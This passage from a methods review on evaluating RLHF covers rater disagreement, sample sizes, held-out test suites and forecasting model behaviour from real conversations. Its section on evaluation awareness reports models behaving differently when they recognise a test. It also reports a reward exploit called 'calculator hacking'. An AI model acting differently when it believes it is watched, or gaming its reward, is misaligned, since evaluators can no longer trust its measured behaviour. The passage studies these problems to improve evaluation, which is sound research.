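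The psychiatrists might disagree less about preference pairs. A consistent difference in strictness lowers the intraclass correlation, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer of two. On boundaries, however, the stricter psychiatrist gave nearly every response the same score, so those scores would rarely help to choose between two answers. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so some of the variation may come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

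The paper also contradicts itself about the harm scales, saying first that 5 is the best score on every scale and later that higher harm scores mean more potential harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries averaged more than 4.7 on both harm scales, which could mean that the responses seemed either very safe or very dangerous.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach in advance, keeping their ratings separate and reporting agreement for each quality. This would let researchers see whose standards a policy meets, but not whether patients improve. As one psychiatrist pointed out, telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

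### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, can also make results misleading if the policy behaves differently because of it. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may instead behave badly if it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Models can pick up several kinds of clue that they are being tested, such as multiple-choice formatting or a question from a well-known benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context, so rewriting exam questions as casual messages may not hide a test from them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real-use prompts from the internal activity of each of six models,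 with an AUC above 0.7. That activity may only reflect differences in writing style, so the result doesn't prove that the models thought they were being tested.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which models that had been told they were in real use still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

Evaluation awareness matters especially for RLHF research because training can change it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a large reinforcement-learning run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. Suppose a policy misbehaves on 10% of prompts when it doesn't recognise a test and on 2% when it does. At those two rates of awareness, its measured misbehaviour would fall from 9.8% to 8.4%,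 although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed. A researcher could mistake this drop for a benefit of the training.

The obvious remedy is to test on real prompts, as OpenAI has done. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real conversations to see how accurate their forecasts had been. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

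With natural prompts, the models showed signs of evaluation awareness far less often than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts was right in seven.

The challenging prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had given bad responses to them, so they didn't represent ordinary traffic.

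The method predicted exact rates less well. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its prediction was closer than an assumption of no change, but its overall accuracy was no better. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from using older conversations. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

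Such differences are harder to avoid when a model uses tools. A conversation about a recipe can continue from the stored text alone, but a coding assistant needs the files and programs from the original session, or a convincing imitation of them. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools but consider this a central challenge for the method.

Few researchers outside the large companies have access to recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from WildChat instead, the forecasts were weaker but still informative. An academic group could do the same to compare policies before and after RLHF, but it would have no production data of its own to check the forecasts against.

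Replaying a conversation also stops at the model's next reply, so it can show how often a policy gives a sycophantic answer but not what the user does afterwards. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from how users respond, which shows at least the first effects of the model's answer. But this works best when users notice that something is wrong, and a user who receives a flattering answer may just thank the model.

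## Choosing test sets for a research claim

Few research groups can follow users after they act on an answer, or check forecasts against a product's real traffic, so most have to choose among cheaper tests. They should choose tests that fit the claim their paper makes, but they often choose by cost instead.

### What researchers report

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. They list 22 such studies, but one of these papers is also listed among those that had not, so the share could be exactly half. Only 41% of the studies with participants included any non-experts. Eighteen gave the number of participants, and the median was 19.

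The review covers preference-based reinforcement learning, an older field in which agents learn from comparisons and rankings. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as a broader category that also includes feedback such as ratings and written corrections. The review excludes work on language models, so it can't show how often RLHF researchers test chatbots with people.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite the review as a reason to test their method with people. The method learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They first tested it with simulated ratings, which allow large experiments but miss people's systematic biases. Eight people then rated clips of a robot arm and a hopping robot, using from 4 to 12 rating levels and often giving different ratings to clips with nearly the same built-in reward. The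 method still beat an older rating-based method on both tasks.

The human test was much narrower than the simulated one, with one rival method instead of up to four. Muslimani and Taylor's own human test was also narrower than their simulated one. They tested their method with a simulated teacher in 36 combinations of algorithm and task, then with 16 people against one rival on two tasks, which they chose because those tasks needed few comparisons. Even so, each session took an hour or more.

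In both studies, people supplied only the training labels. The researchers still used the task's built-in reward to decide which method had won, and they had told participants what good behaviour looked like, for example that a pole swinging higher is better. These experiments show that a method can cope with human inconsistency, but not that people like what it produces.

Recent language-model papers vary more in how they evaluate. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues used one simulator for both training and testing, Naous and colleagues used Gemini to grade their assistants, and Lai and colleagues mostly used standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues asked 360 people to tell simulated replies from real ones. Four papers are too few to show how common each choice is.

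### Where to start

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for starting with simulation. It distinguishes the ideal goal, such as a helpful and honest assistant, from the formal goal that stands in for it, such as annotators' choices. A new loss function only affects how well the trained model meets the formal goal. A public benchmark score also depends on whether the benchmark's judge favors the same responses as the annotators, so a method could learn the annotators' preferences perfectly and gain nothing on MT-Bench.

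Sun and colleagues used one reward model, Nemotron-4 340B, both to label the training data and to score the trained policies. When they compared two sets of training prompts, the reward model's scores rose clearly during training and showed which set was better, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to distinguish them. They conclude that their setup is the better testbed. But some of that difference is to be expected, because the policies were trained on Nemotron's preferences and not on those of MT-Bench's judge.

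Natural data is also useful at the start of a project for finding out which failures are worth fixing. A researcher who reads two hundred real conversations might find that users complain most about something a simulator never produces.

Objective pairs are as practical as a gold model for testing every checkpoint. They also measure abilities that don't depend on anyone's taste, such as whether a new method makes a reward model worse at recognising correct arithmetic.

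Researchers who start with simulation disagree with those who start with natural data about whether control is worth some loss of fidelity. Lee and colleagues gave each simulated teacher one human-like flaw, and this approach can show whether fidelity matters for a particular comparison. If method A beats method B with perfect labels, with some labels flipped, and with gold models from two developers, the simulator's flaws probably don't explain the result. If the ranking changes, as it did for PPO and best-of-n when AlpacaFarm's labels became too consistent, researchers need human judgments to find out which simulation was right.

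The case for objective pairs depends on whether the test set can leave out requests where no fact settles which response is better. It can for a claim about arithmetic, but for a claim about general helpfulness, leaving them out can reverse the result. Suppose a new method wins 60% of comparisons on checkable requests and 45% on the rest. If 40% of requests are checkable, it wins 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51% overall. If only 20% are, it wins 48%. A test set of only checkable requests would give 60% in both cases.

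### Matching evidence to claims

| Claim | Suitable test set | Second check | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method resists overoptimization | Simulated: gold scores throughout training, against a baseline stopped at its best checkpoint | A gold model from another developer, then human votes on a few checkpoints | Whether training on human labels goes wrong in the same way |
| A reward model is more accurate | Objective pairs for correctness, or human votes for taste, including answers from the policy it will train | Train a policy with the old and the new reward model | Whether it suits other policies and training methods |
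| A model is more helpful to users | Natural: real requests, with people comparing the old and new versions directly | Ratings after users have acted on the answers | Effects that take months, and users unlike those in the sample |
| A model is more truthful | Objective: questions with known answers, which the model answers in its own words | Experts check the factual claims in its answers to real requests | Truthfulness where nobody can check |

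The last claim needs a test of the policy's own answers, because stored pairs only show whether a model can recognise a true answer. Researchers should also count wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose a policy used to get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training it gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 40. Its accuracy has fallen by 15 points, but it now makes 25 fewer false statements. Whether the policy has become more truthful depends on how truthfulness is defined, so the paper should define it before reporting the score.

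### A new regulariser, step by step

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tested a change to DPO that is meant to prevent overoptimization. Ordinary DPO keeps learning from stored answers even after the policy has stopped writing anything like them. The new method multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

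weight = (policy / start for the preferred answer) × (policy / start for the rejected answer)

Suppose the preferred answer is now half as likely as under the starting model, and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The weight is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the pair hardly affects training. A cap on the weight stops a few pairs from dominating training.

The first test used a gold reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. With a weak KL penalty, plain DPO and most of the competing methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse. The new method kept improving or levelled off, and stayed much closer to the starting model.

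This is the right kind of test for the claim. But Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, so the most important comparison is between the new method and plain DPO stopped at its peak. If the two performed equally well, the new method would be a smaller advance than the final scores suggest, but it would still be useful, because researchers working with human feedback have no gold score they can use to decide when to stop.

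Nguyen and colleagues then trained policies on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They used a trained reward model, and GPT-4 in place of human judges, to compare each policy's replies with the dataset's preferred replies.

| Method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| New regulariser | 84.6% | 74.0% |

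The new regulariser ranks first with both judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, its 2.9-point lead over plain DPO is more than four times the standard error across three training runs of each. On AlpacaEval, it scored 6.3% and plain DPO 5.8%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 805 prompts.

The length penalty gains two points when the reward model is the judge but loses 13 when GPT-4 is. GPT-4 may have marked down good replies for being short, or the penalty may have removed useful content without lowering the reward model's score. Plain DPO also scores higher on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but GPT-4 judged those too, so they add little evidence. Human raters could settle the question by comparing the two policies directly. If the length-penalised policy also lost on prompts where the two replies were about equally long, a preference for length would be a poor explanation.

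The study has no objective pairs or human votes, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose the researchers test the new regulariser on objective pairs, scoring each answer with the policy's implicit reward, β × log(policy / start). With β at 0.05, a correct answer that is three times as likely as it was at the start scores 0.055, and a wrong one that is 1.5 times as likely scores 0.020, so the policy gets that pair right. Both versions get 71% of pairs right, and they do equally well at answering similar questions themselves.

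Finally, people compare the two versions' answers to 2,000 real requests, and the new version wins only 46% of the time. That is 3.6 standard errors below 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Averaging the three results would be a mistake because they measure different things. The gold scores still support the claim that the method resists overoptimization in simulation. The objective tests make it less likely that voters were punishing factual errors. The votes contradict any claim that the method makes a better assistant, at least with these settings.

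To find the cause, the researchers can use the gold model to score the same 2,000 pairs of answers. If plain DPO also scores higher there, the change of prompts or training data probably explains the reversal. If the new version scores higher, the gold model is a poor stand-in for these voters, and the first test is also in doubt. The regulariser may be too strong for human labels, since the best KL coefficient in AlpacaFarm differed tenfold between human and simulated feedback. The researchers could try a weaker setting, but they would need new votes to test it.

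### How many comparisons

The number of votes a study needs depends on the smallest difference it has to detect. For a direct comparison between two policies,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 in the brackets sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good policies will appear to differ in one study out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the policies are nearly equal.

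| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 53% | about 2,180 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. Dropping ties raises it further. If 20% of votes are ties, researchers have to collect 980 to keep 784.

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, which they aren't if several people judge the same pair of answers. When two policies are about equal and two raters agree on 66% of pairs, the correlation between their votes is 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32. With m votes per pair, the total number of votes has to grow by a factor of

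1 + (m − 1) × 0.32

Collecting five votes per pair multiplies the number of votes the study needs by 2.28, from 784 to about 1,790. Several votes per pair are worth paying for in a test set for reward models, where each label has to be reliable. For estimating a win rate, it is better to spend the money on more prompts.

More votes can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose a new method wins 52% of comparisons against a baseline on average, but its win rate varies between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of two points. In about one pair in six, the model trained with the new method will be worse than the baseline model. Collecting 4,900 votes on that pair would only measure its win rate more precisely.

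A small study is also weak evidence that a difference doesn't exist. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between demographic groups and call this encouraging for real-world use. But on the task with 12 participants, their summary measure of learning was 26% lower with women's labels than with men's (p = 0.085). A sample of 12 is too small to tell whether that is chance or a large real difference.

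### Training and testing on the same signal

A method can look better than it is if the model that judges it also guided its training. Sun and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They trained policies of two sizes and measured win rates against the starting model, always with Nemotron as the judge. In online training, the policy writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model scores them.

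| Training | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs that Nemotron labelled | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online, using Nemotron's own scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, using a reward model trained on Nemotron's labels | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online training beats DPO when it has direct access to the judge, but does much worse than DPO when it first has to learn the judge's preferences from labels, as it would with people. In the second case, the learned reward kept rising while Nemotron's score fell. Someone who read only the first two rows would pick the wrong method for a project with human labels. Sun and colleagues point this out, and note that a better reward model could change the result.

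Using the same signal for training and evaluation can be valid. Developers who train a coding model on test results and want it to pass tests do have access to the judge, though they still need tests that the model didn't train on. It's a problem when a paper uses the same model to train and to judge, then makes a claim about people.

Using a different judge from the same model family, or human votes from the website that supplied the training data, only partly solves this. The paper should state which model or people supplied the training labels, which helped choose the settings, and which gave the final verdict.

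### Leaked prompts and unseen tests

Test prompts can leak into training data, as judgments can. Suppose a policy wins 50% of comparisons on new prompts and 90% on prompts it saw in training. If a tenth of the test prompts were in its training data, it will score 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54%, and the extra four points won't carry over to new prompts. Much of this error cancels when the baseline trained on the same data, but not when the paper's contribution is a new dataset. Searching the training data for exact copies of test prompts misses paraphrases, such as the same exam question with different names.

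Choosing settings on a test set also inflates the winner's score, as choosing among private variants does on Arena. With 1,024 prompts and win rates near 50%, the best of 20 equally good settings will score about three points above average if their errors are independent. Sun and colleagues avoided this by using 1,024 prompts to choose settings and checkpoints and another 1,024 from the same source for the final results. They also tested on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts to see whether the gains held on a different kind of request. The gains did hold for the best 8-billion-parameter policy, which had a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval and 78.6% on the final 1,024 prompts.

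The developers of Tulu 3, the family of open models that Malik and colleagues used, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. They chose their training data and settings using a development suite, and kept a second suite unseen until the end. The two suites test similar skills in different ways. For instruction following, the development suite included IFEval, and the unseen suite included a new set of constraints. Testing on new constraints is harder than testing on held-back IFEval prompts, which would contain the same types of constraint.

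An unseen suite doesn't help with faults it shares with the development suite. If a model judge that likes long answers scores open-ended requests in both, a policy can pass the unseen test by writing more. Once a team uses the unseen results to make a decision, such as changing the method, the suite becomes part of development, and the team needs fresh prompts or fresh votes for the final claim.
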